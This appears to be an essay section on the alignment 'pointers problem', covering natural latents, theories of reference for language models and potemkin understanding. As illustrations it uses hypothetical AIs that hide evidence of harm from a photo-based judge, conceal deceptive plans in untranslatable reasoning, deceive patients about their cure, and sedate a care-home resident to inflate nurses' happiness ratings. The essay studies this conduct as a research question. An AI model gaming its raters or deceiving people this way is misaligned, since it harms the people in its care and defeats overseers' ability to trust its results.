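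A learner needs only a few examples to learn roughly what a word means. That is enough for fetching a dog, but an AI that searches hard for the best plan could exploit the difference between its rough understanding of "harm" and what people mean by the word.

### Few possible meanings or few likely ones

A commenter on the 2024 essay objected that the number of possible meanings might be immense, as long as children and adults expect the same ones. Suppose Alice has to find Bob, who could be anywhere in the galaxy, and his message is just "the moon". She knows which moon he means because they both come from Earth, and she knows that moon has only one base. Their shared background makes the short message sufficient.

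Picking out a meaning with prior probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If a child gives the meaning "dog" a prior probability of 1/8, three bits are enough, even if $2^{100}$ other meanings share the remaining 7/8. The counting argument therefore shows that few meanings are likely, which is weaker than showing that few are possible. The commenter accepted this weaker claim.

If the world leaves only a few good candidates, an AI that studies the same world should find them too. But if the candidates are few because human brains favour them, the AI also needs to learn human expectations. A language model can pick up many of these from human writing, but those expectations may be least reliable where people have written little.

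The same commenter suggested that people describe the world from no particular viewpoint partly because they need to talk to one another. Alice and Bob see the furniture in a room from different angles, and a system that only had to predict its own sensations might form variables centred on itself. This is less of a worry for a language model, because it mostly learns to predict what people have told each other.

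Another commenter pointed out that people have more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate far more concepts than they have words for. The ease with which children learn words is evidence only about the concepts that have words. Someone can explain over an evening what she wants from a friendship, even though no single word covers it, so two minds may share many more variables than they have words for.

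### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell need a reason why different minds would form the same variable, and they find it in natural latents. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows $\Lambda$, neither part provides any further information about the other. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
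- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates this with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. He adds his own purple lines to make a second picture. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because they contain everything the pictures share and nothing else. A list of the green lines plus Alice's purple ones would meet the mediation condition but not redundancy, because nobody could work out her purple lines from Bob's picture. A list of half the green lines would meet redundancy but not mediation, because the pictures would still have the other half in common.

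The conditions are easier to measure with coins. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two types of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it ten times in the morning and ten times in the afternoon. The chance of heads is 50% on the first flip, but after one head, the chance that the next flip is also heads rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. One flip helps predict another only because it is evidence about the type of coin. Someone who already knows that the coin is the 90% type would expect the same from the afternoon flips whatever happened in the morning, so mediation holds exactly.

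Redundancy holds only approximately, because ten flips occasionally point to the wrong type. Her uncertainty about the type is one bit before the flips and averages about 0.003 bits after ten, so the type is very nearly a natural latent over the two sessions. After a single flip, her uncertainty would still be 0.47 bits, so the type is not a natural latent over individual flips. Whether a variable is natural therefore depends on how we divide the world into parts.

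### From one agent's variables to another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's latent variable can be computed from another's. They make two assumptions about the agents, again called Alice and Bob:

1. They divide some part of the world into the same two pieces, and they give the same probability to everything they might observe there.
2. Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the pieces, as in the mediation condition.

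Bob's model can otherwise take any form. Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because Bob's variable accounts for everything the two pieces have in common. Alice can work out her variable from either piece, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. In the coin example, Bob might think about the exact distribution of metal in the coin and have no notion of "type", but anyone who knew the distribution could work out the type.

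The redundancy condition is necessary because Alice's guarantee has to cover every latent variable Bob is allowed to use. He could use the whole of $X_1$, since someone who knows all of $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from $X_1$ alone. Bob could also use the whole of $X_2$, so her variable must be computable from $X_2$ alone too, as the redundancy condition requires.

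The result also holds when the two conditions are only approximately true. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does it all again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly certain from the second, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. This figure is easy to check roughly. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$, so the majority is in doubt only for biases within 0.03 of one half. Those make up 6% of the range, and the doubt there is about one bit. If $\epsilon_{\mathrm{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$ are the errors in mediation and redundancy, the uncertainty about the majority for someone who knows the bias is at most

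$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\mathrm{red}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

Someone who thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" can therefore get her answer from someone who thinks in exact biases. The reverse doesn't work, because "mostly heads" could mean any bias between one half and one. The first direction helps with the pointers problem, because if Alice is a person and Bob an AI, the AI can know far more than she does and still answer her, as long as what she cares about can be computed from what it knows.

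The part of an AI's reasoning that doesn't translate may still be dangerous. A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that if an important step looks like gibberish, people should count this as a failure to understand the AI rather than leave the step out of the translation, because it could hide a deceptive plan. Wentworth replied that AIs may well use many variables that don't translate, but he chose to begin with the ones people can share because he thought those were probably easier to understand.

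### Where the guarantee runs out

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is demanding, because people mostly want help from AIs that predict better than they do. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a co-author acknowledged that the theorem can fail when the predictions agree only approximately, although a related version based on an idealised theory of prediction avoids this. A commenter said that, under a more robust theorem, a superintelligence would need approximate counterparts of people's variables wherever it predicted only slightly better than people.

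Another commenter noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. The judge who ranks plans by photographs has this problem, since a hidden killing isn't a natural latent over the photographs. It may be one over a wider range of evidence, because empty houses, missing relatives and fresh graves would each reveal it. But people who hide a killing try to remove this redundant evidence, and an AI that learned to hide things would do the same.

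The 2025 theorem may also cover fewer cases than Wentworth and Lorell hoped. Earlier versions of the theory allowed some randomness in how a latent variable depends on the evidence, but the theorem uses a stricter kind of variable. They thought they had proved that whenever a variable of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, but they withdrew the proof after finding a fatal flaw. One of them also warned that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused".

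Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the speakers still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

They ran one small test on real data in 2024. A standard program sorted about 150 iris flowers into groups by the length and width of their petals and sepals. Lorell ran it twice from different starting points, to stand for two people who form their own categories. A flower's group in one run carried 1.57 bits of information, and knowing its group in the other run left only 0.22 bits uncertain, so the runs shared about 86% of the information in their categories. The theory's upper limits on that uncertainty were looser, at 0.37 and 0.44 bits, and they ignored small differences in what the two runs predicted about new flowers. Both runs also used the same four measurements,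 and two minds that noticed different things about flowers might not have agreed so well.

### Gases, dogs and friendship

The theory works best for physical things. The temperature of a gas is a good natural latent because a reading in one corner of the container gives the temperature everywhere, and once you know the temperature, observing the molecules in one corner doesn't help you predict those in another. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* sketches an account of solid objects such as teacups. A teacup keeps its shape, and if it moves around enough, its shape is all that connects its state now with its state much later. Its path is also a natural latent, because you can work out where the whole cup went from the path of any one particle. "Teacup" might then name a group of similar shapes, and "free fall" a group of similar paths. Wentworth and Lorell list large gaps in this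 sketch. They haven't established which features of a shape determine its group or how to separate two objects in one scene, and the sketch doesn't cover adjectives or soft objects.

In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticized this choice of examples. It described trying to learn the theory from examples that were often about gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees, and very rarely about friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, even though much of the debate is about whether an AI could share concepts like these. It proposed testing the mathematics on a fixed list of nouns, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

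Friendship shows what such a test would involve. The two parts could be everything that two people do for each other in the first half of a year and everything they do in the second half. An observer could probably tell from either half that they are friends, although a single hospital visit might be made out of duty. Mediation is harder to satisfy. If the two people also share an office, their lunches in spring predict their lunches in autumn whether or not they are friends. The variable that accounts for the whole connection is then something like "everything lasting about these two people's relationship", which is broader than what people mean by friendship. The test is difficult even to set up for goodness, because it isn't clear which two parts of the world would each reveal it.

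Commenters also questioned more ordinary words. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An AI could still learn this from watching people, but it would learn more about human bodies and habits than about furniture.

Another commenter proposed "honesty", which AI developers often name as a goal. A person who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, yet few would call this dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. The commenter worried that honesty might make sense only between agents of roughly equal standing, and that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. Others noted that many people accept an ambush in war but condemn a false surrender. One of them suggested that disapproval is part of what "dishonest" means. If so, two observers could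 agree on every fact about the ambush and still disagree about whether it was dishonest, and a theory of shared predictions can't settle that disagreement.

### Depression without a single variable

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski considers what happens when the AI has no counterpart for something a person values. In the depression example, a hidden condition would cause low mood, poor sleep, exhaustion and other symptoms. Many psychologists believe instead that these problems reinforce one another. For example, poor sleep causes exhaustion, exhaustion keeps a person at home, and being alone lowers their mood, which makes it harder to sleep.

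With five symptoms that a patient either has or lacks, the two pictures compare as follows.

| | One hidden condition | Linked symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities needed to describe how symptoms go together | 11 | Up to 31 |
| Effect of curing only the poor sleep | The other symptoms stay | The other symptoms may improve |
| Can someone without symptoms be depressed? | Yes | The question has no clear meaning |

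A model with the hidden condition needs 11 probabilities, one for how common the condition is and two for each of the five symptoms, with and without the condition. A model that omits it needs 31, because the symptoms can combine in 32 ways and the probabilities must sum to one. So a brain with limited memory has good reason to use the hidden condition, even if nothing in the patient matches it. Demski argues that people invent latent variables because they are convenient and then come to care about them as though they were real.

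Natural latents don't help here. If poor sleep directly causes exhaustion, the two are still correlated among people who are equally depressed, so "depressed" fails the mediation condition.

Demski then supposes that people can't hold the detailed picture in mind but want to get rid of depression, and that an AI has the detailed picture but no variable for depression. In principle, the AI should be able to help them better than they can help themselves. But aiming to make them believe their depression is cured would lead it to deceive them, and adopting their simpler picture would waste its detailed one. The AI could also find the closest translation of "depression" into its own variables and act on that. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but the closest translation may still be bad, and then the AI ought to recognise the failure instead of acting on it.

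### Standards people would endorse

Demski instead proposes judging the AI from the point of view of the people it is helping. Let $D$ be how depressed a patient really is, according to a person's world model, and let $\hat{D}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ and $\hat{D}_{\mathrm{person}}$ be the AI's estimate and the person's. Demski wants the person to have good reason to believe that $\hat{D}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ follows $D$. Agreement between $\hat{D}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ and $\hat{D}_{\mathrm{person}}$ isn't enough, since the AI could achieve this by changing the person's mind. This standard doesn't require $D$ to be one of the AI's variables, because the comparison takes place in the person's model.

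She may even believe that the AI's estimate is better than hers. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory. An AI should likewise pursue people's values using whatever models those people would accept as good at tracking the things they care about. Demski adds that if a variable has no counterpart in the world, it is up to people to decide what would count as tracking it better. They might drop the word "depression" and restate what they want in other terms.

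In a comment on Wentworth's original essay, Demski argued that the AI therefore has to learn both what people want and what they would accept as evidence. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans are untrustworthy even if it has copied someone's values perfectly. Readers had objected to an earlier version of this idea because human beliefs are often terrible. Demski replied that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not the ones they hold.

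Wentworth disagreed in part. He expected that a general method for finding counterparts exists, and that it could be made to report an error in cases like the ghosts instead of returning a wrong answer. But he accepted that there is no obviously correct way to handle these errors, and that handling them would require Demski's approach.

The proposal's weakness is that a person can misjudge who deserves her trust. She trusts the psychiatrist partly because patients visibly get better. With an AI whose results are harder to check, she would have to rely more on how impressive it seems, and an AI could learn to seem impressive. Demski would let people examine the AI's design for signs that it is trying to fool them, which would help if they knew what to look for.

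### A loose picture that many hypotheses refine

In her review of Wentworth's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a loose basic model, with a map from every detailed hypothesis back to it. Her formal model gives one explanation of how a person could keep their values after learning that depression has no single cause.

Kosoy's basic model may give only a range for the probability that an action leads to an outcome, whereas an ordinary model gives a definite probability. Suppose someone's basic model has two states, "ill" with a reward of 0 and "well" with a reward of 1. She believes only that treatment has a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 of making an ill person well within a year. A detailed hypothesis refines this model if its states map onto "ill" and "well" in a way that keeps the probability of recovery with treatment within that range.

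The hypothesis of a single hidden condition with a recovery rate of 50% passes easily. The hypothesis of linked symptoms, which has 32 combinations, might also pass. Its map could count a patient as ill if he has at least three of the five symptoms, and it would pass if the recovery rate for each of those combinations is within the range. Each combination then has the reward of the basic state it maps to, so the user's values still apply.

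Kosoy also wants the AI to start from the user's own prior beliefs, so that the user has reason to trust it. Kosoy argues that such an AI can still contribute something, even if it shares a sensible user's values and beliefs, because it can observe and do different things. In particular, it can use a computer to work through hypotheses that the user couldn't handle.

The model doesn't specify where the maps come from. A rival hypothesis could make the same predictions about patients but use a map that counts them as ill only if they have at least four symptoms. The two maps differ on the ten combinations with exactly three symptoms, and no amount of data about patients can show which map is right. Kosoy lists this kind of ambiguity among her model's unresolved questions.

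### What conversation can settle

The AI could ask the user whether she would call someone ill who can't sleep, is always exhausted and has stopped seeing friends. She knows the answer, and it can settle what no number of patient records could. She can also correct the AI's assumptions. She might say that the number of symptoms doesn't matter, and that anyone who can't get out of bed is ill whatever else is true of him. The AI could hardly learn from a reward or a ranking that counting symptoms was the wrong approach.

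People can also refer to things they can't describe, by deferring to someone who can. A child who knows only that a gazelle is some kind of animal can still ask to see one at the zoo. Similarly, the user can tell the AI to treat whatever a good psychiatrist would call depression, which is close to the kind of standard Demski wants. This works when experts exist and she can recognise them. It doesn't help someone who has stopped believing in ghosts and wonders which of his values to keep, since nobody is an expert on that.

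Asking also becomes less practical as the AI's picture gets more detailed. The user could go through all 32 combinations of five symptoms in an afternoon, but 30 symptoms have more than a billion combinations. The AI would have to generalise from a small sample of her answers, using its own idea of which cases are alike.

Some of the questions would need concepts she doesn't have. Carey argues that people can acquire new concepts while learning words, as children do with numbers, so an AI might teach the user enough about linked symptoms for her to judge the difficult cases. But the AI would have to choose how to explain them. If it describes depression as a cycle that takes hold once enough symptoms reinforce one another, she may set the threshold at four symptoms. If it describes what each symptom does to a person's day, she may set it at two. Both explanations could be accurate, and she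 may have had no prior view that favoured either answer.

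## Whether a language model's words are about the world

A word can refer to something its speaker can't identify. A child who doesn't know what a gazelle looks like can still ask to see one, and if the zookeeper shows her an okapi, she hasn't seen what she asked for, even if she is delighted. This challenges critics of the language view, who say that words pick out only variables in the listener's model. If words can refer to things that neither speaker nor listener could identify, a language model's word "happiness" might already be about happiness, whatever its internal variables are like. A theory of reference would then support Ngo's claim that people can find the right variable by saying what they mean.

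### Twin Earth and the elm

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued for it with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, called XYZ for short, instead of H₂O. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell the two liquids apart. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth with exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and his double's refers to XYZ. Chemists who later analyze the liquids discover what the two words already referred to.

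Putnam explains this by describing how people introduce such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "This is water" means that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass. Finding out whether something is the same liquid may take a lot of scientific work. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker withdraws the definition.

What other words refer to depends partly on other people. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were identical, yet his "elm" referred to elms. He explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings can talk about gold without knowing how to test for it, because they rely on the few people who do. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone.

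The view is now widely held, and the New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." Externalism also eases Wentworth's dilemma about whose world model an AI should use. If a villager in 1750 cared about having water, an AI that knows chemistry can look for H₂O, even though the villager's model has no variable for it. Likewise, Newton and Einstein could have meant the same thing by "gravity" while disagreeing about its nature. The word "ghost" remains a problem because its history doesn't trace back to anything real.

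However, what a word refers to isn't always what the speaker cares about. A thirsty villager wouldn't mind drinking XYZ if it quenched his thirst as well as water, but a bride would probably mind a ring that only looked like gold. "Water" and "gold" refer in the same way, so an AI can't use a theory of reference to work out which of these people would accept the substitute.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

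None of this shows that a machine trained on text can refer to anything. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to one islander in the other's place. Small talk goes well. When she describes a catapult she made for throwing coconuts, the octopus can get by with praise like what it has seen before. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon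 out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer.

The octopus story is a weak prediction of what text can teach. The octopus has seen only two people's messages, while a language model is trained on a vast number of accounts of bears, sticks and weapons, and can give sensible advice about all three. Many current models also learn from images. But good advice doesn't refute the argument, because Bender and Koller could say that the islander supplies the meaning when she reads the advice. Answering them requires showing how the advice could be about bears before she reads it.

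### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, try to show this with externalism. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since it was Gödel who proved the theorem.

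Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back, through the people who used it before him, to Peano himself, while the ants' marks have no such history. Luke's knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because he may have met the name only once, in an article consisting of that one false sentence. In that case, everything he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

A language model could be trained on the article that Luke read and produce the sentence he sent. Its input is a string of symbols, but the people who wrote them were using the name "Peano" to refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history of use may be enough to make the name refer to him when the model produces it, even if the model can't grasp it. People who argue that form alone can't yield reference overlook this history.

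Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model's use of the name continues the history in the right way. A speaker may need some intention to use a word as her community does. This intention can't be elaborate, because small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference. Ants don't have even a simple one, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do. They also ask only whether a model's words refer, and the words might do so even if the model itself doesn't refer to anything by using them.

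*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the stricter side, pointing out that Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, thought a speaker must intend to defer to others in order to borrow a word's reference from them. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), avoid the question of intentions by comparing models with libraries. A library has no intentions, but the words in its books refer. On their account, a model's words can refer because the model copies them from meaningful text in a way that is sensitive to what makes that text intelligible. This account is hardest to apply to new names for new things, which can't have inherited a reference. An AI that knows more than people would presumably coin many such names, and their reference would matter most to anyone checking its plans.

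### Why H₂O and not oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't in general determine what it refers to, even when people use the word. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth because the word's history leads back to H₂O, and Ostertag asks what this explains.

His argument depends on an account of explanation in which every "why" question contains a contrast, and the answer has to name something present in one case and missing in the other. For example, asking why John developed paresis means asking why he did and, say, José and Maryan didn't. Paresis is a late effect of untreated syphilis. If John alone had untreated syphilis, that is a good answer, even though only about one in ten untreated cases leads to paresis.

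Ostertag then puts two questions about the word:

1. Why does "water" refer to H₂O and not to XYZ? The history gives an answer, because people on Earth have dealt with H₂O and never with XYZ.
2. Why does "water" refer to H₂O and not to oxygen? The history gives no answer, because there was oxygen wherever there was H₂O. If the word traces back to one, it traces back to the other.

Appealing to experts to repair the theory raises further problems. Chemists might be said to use "water" only for pure H₂O and never for pure oxygen, but they also ask for a glass of water and get something impure, so the rest of us would have to defer only to what they say in scientific settings. Even there, a chemist running a warm water bath and a chemist measuring the effect of isotopes want different things when they ask for water. And if the theory explains reference by what experts can distinguish and which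 of their uses people defer to, it relies on the kind of abilities and attitudes it was supposed to do without.

A defender could reply that people never called air "water", although air contains oxygen. This is a fair point about history, but it depends on people's ability to tell air from water, so the history has to include how they sorted things as well as what was in front of them.

This difficulty also affects words that matter to the pointers problem, such as "happy". Most people learned the word from cases in which someone was happy, looked happy, and seemed happy to the speaker. All three are part of the word's history, as oxygen is part of the history of "water", so history alone doesn't settle which one the word refers to. Demski's two readings of the bridge labels have the same problem. An appeal to history rules out exotic meanings that nobody has encountered, but not the similar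 ones that worry the critics.

Ostertag accepts that language models' outputs could refer if the models have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition is met.

### Five positions and a sixth

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate by two kinds of meaning. Inferential semantics consists of relations between expressions, such as "buys a car" implying "buys a vehicle", while referential semantics relates expressions to the world.

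| Position | Inferential? | Referential? | What reference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | |
| Inference only | Yes | No | |
| Mapping | Yes | Yes | A world model whose structure matches the world's |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | The history of the words |
| Chatbots only | Yes | After human feedback | Conversation with people |

Bender and Koller hold the first of these positions, and Mandelkern and Linzen hold the fourth. Ostertag's view fits none of the rows. He denies that history alone is enough to establish the fourth position, but would accept that models refer if they had the right intentions.

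Søgaard thinks the first position reduces to the second. Language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to infer what comes next, and to do that well they need to know, for example, that cars are vehicles. He objects that the fourth position is too generous, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection to its training text as any other model, and so would count as understanding it. He favours a sixth position, in which reference comes from both structure and history. Colour words might get their reference mainly from a model's internal map of colours, and proper names mainly from their history.

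Søgaard objects to the chatbots-only position because fine-tuning might leave a model unchanged if it was already good enough. There would then be two identical files, only one of which produces words that refer, and copies of both would spread across the internet. Søgaard finds this absurd, but externalists already accept something similar about Oscar and his double, who are alike in every thought but refer to different liquids.

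*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière that an internal state refers only if it carries information about the world and some process of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. Fine-tuning is a process of selection. If raters rewarded a model for plans that made people look happy, fine-tuning might give the relevant state the function of tracking how people look. On this theory, bad feedback could change what the model's internal states are about as well as what the model does, which is a problem for the view that natural-language feedback solves the pointers problem.

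### Kettles that are happy

Putnam later produced an argument that threatens reference altogether, for people as much as for machines. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) restates it simply. Suppose a room contains only Ann, Ben, a kettle and a spoon. Ann is happy and holding the kettle, and nothing else in the room is happy or holding anything. Now suppose we swap Ann with the kettle, and Ben with the spoon, in everything the words refer to.

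| Words | Ordinary reference | Exchanged reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | The kettle |
| "The kettle" | The kettle | Ann |
| "Is happy" | Ann only | The kettle only |
| "Is holding" | Ann to the kettle | The kettle to Ann |

"Ann is happy" is still true, because "Ann" now refers to the kettle and "is happy" applies to the kettle. "Ann is holding the kettle" is also still true, and "Ben is happy" is still false. In general, let $\pi$ be any rearrangement of the things in the room. If every name that referred to $x$ now refers to $\pi(x)$, and every predicate that applied to $x$ now applies to $\pi(x)$, every sentence keeps its truth value. Four named things allow $4! = 24$ such schemes, counting the ordinary one, and twenty allow about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

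Putnam goes further and argues that almost any consistent theory is true under some assignment of referents, as long as the world contains enough things. If the only rule for choosing an assignment is that what people say should be true, a theory that fits all possible evidence can't be false. Lewis finds this incredible and concludes that something else must constrain reference.

The obvious candidate is causation. On this view, "Ann" refers to Ann because Ann causes people to use the name. Putnam replies that this is "just more theory", because the sentence about causes is also made of words, and an exchanged scheme can make it true by changing what "causes" refers to. Someone who asks the vault's reporter for the truth rather than for what she would believe has the same problem, because the reporter has to interpret that request too.

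Lewis answers that the right assignment has to obey the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. The equivalent for an AI would be something in the training process that favours one variable over another, rather than an extra sentence in the prompt.

His own constraint is that some things are more eligible than others as the referent of a word. The coffee in his cup, the ink in one of his sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up an object of sorts, but it is a poor candidate for what a word refers to. The best candidates match real similarities and differences in nature. Physics discovers the most eligible properties, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more eligible the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to those. The correct assignment best balances the eligibility of the referents with making what people say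 true.

This is close to the idea behind natural latents, that some variables are naturally privileged. Lewis measures this by counting steps from basic physics, while Wentworth and Lorell ask what the parts of a system share. The temperature of a gas probably ranks high on both measures. Happiness is extremely far from physics by Lewis's count, and so is "what a judge believes about someone's happiness". Lewis allows that rabbits may be hardly more eligible than undetached parts of rabbits. His answer rules out the happy kettle, but it may not distinguish happiness from closely related concepts.

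Lewis's answer is also about what words refer to, and a network in training doesn't have to conform to it. A learner that looks for the shortest description of its labels also balances fit against simplicity, but in the vault example, enough mistaken labels could outweigh the simplicity of the truth. Lewis calls the terms of his own trade-off vague.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Even if these difficulties can be solved and a model's word "happiness" does refer to happiness, the model could still be wrong about what happiness is. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it is worse in his fingers than in his ankles. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, but gives up the idea when the doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The doctor could correct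 his belief about arthritis because the patient had been talking about arthritis all along.

Suppose an AI plans the days of residents in a care home. The managers told it to make the residents happy and trained it on ratings nurses gave after seeing each resident once a week. For one resident, it considers two plans, which score as follows on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Plan | Her happiness during the week | How happy she looks to the nurse |
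|---|---|---|
| Her daughter visits | 8 | 5, because the daughter has just left |
| A mild sedative | 3 | 9 |

The AI chooses the sedative. It could do so for either of two reasons, and in both cases its word "happiness" refers to happiness. It may believe that the resident is happier on the sedative, which would be a false belief about happiness, like the patient's false belief about his thigh. A doctor's explanation might then correct it. Or it may correctly say that she was happier when her daughter came, but choose the sedative anyway because training tied its choices to the nurse's impression. Explaining what "happiness" means wouldn't help in that case, because the AI has made no mistake about it.

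Twin Earth provides a more general argument. Suppose that everything people on the two planets wrote about "water" before 1750 was identical, and that engineers on each planet train a model on those texts, using the same starting weights and the same order. The two models end up with identical weights. If words inherit reference from their history, "water" refers to H₂O when Earth's model uses it and to XYZ when Twin Earth's does. Now put each model in charge of supplies at a station with a tank of each liquid. Given the same readings, they choose the same tank despite the difference in reference, so at most one of them delivers what its own people call water.

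### What a theory of reference can settle

Externalism bears most directly on one of the four conditions for a working pointer, that a counterpart exists. Under externalism, a variable can correspond to something in the world even when the person's model describes that thing badly, as people's models of water did in 1750. But externalism can't establish that the AI's world model contains a variable for the same thing.

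A theory of reference partly settles whether the signal picks out the counterpart. If the theory can rule out things that are similar to happiness, a request for happiness is about happiness even when the speaker misjudges who is happy, so there is a fact about whether the AI has understood her. But developers also train models with scores and rankings, which don't refer to happiness as the word does. And while people can defer to experts who test for gold, happiness has no such experts.

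No theory of reference can settle whether training ties the AI's behaviour to the counterpart, or whether the tie survives a hard search. The two water models have the same weights whether a model's users want H₂O or XYZ, so examining the weights can't show why either model would pass or fail these conditions.

Evidence that models have, or lack, simple intentions to defer would matter to Ostertag, but the care home's managers couldn't predict from it alone which plan their AI will choose. The language side would gain much more from an experiment on the variable a model uses when it says whether someone is happy. If researchers altered that variable and the model's plans changed along with its statements, even for people who are happy but look miserable, then its use of the word and its behaviour would depend on the same variable. It would also help that side if a model that learned it had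 been using the wrong test for happiness changed its plans as well as its wording, as Burge's patient presumably stopped treating his thigh for arthritis. A model that described the sedated resident accurately but kept recommending the sedative would support the critics. To run any of these tests, researchers need cases in which they know more about a person's happiness than the raters did.

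## How closely models' concepts match people's

Researchers can test whether a model shares a concept with people by giving both the same cases and comparing their answers, which doesn't require a theory of reference. If the model applies "harm" to the same cases people do, even cases unlike any in its training text, then it probably has a counterpart for that variable and the word picks it out. Rane, Ho and colleagues, in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that concepts have to match before values can, because what a person can value depends on the concepts she uses to understand the world.

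### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it then had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, though it seemed to recognise the failure when asked. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

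Their argument starts from why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. A single well-chosen question can therefore expose the mistake.

To make this exact, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that labels each string valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of strings $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

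$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A person who gets the keystone right must therefore have the right concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but $f \neq f^*$, and each string it gets wrong is a potemkin. This can happen only if the model misunderstands the concept in a way that people never do. Such a model could pass every test that would convince us a person understands the concept, and still have a different concept.

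Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model made mistakes when using a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
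| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 |

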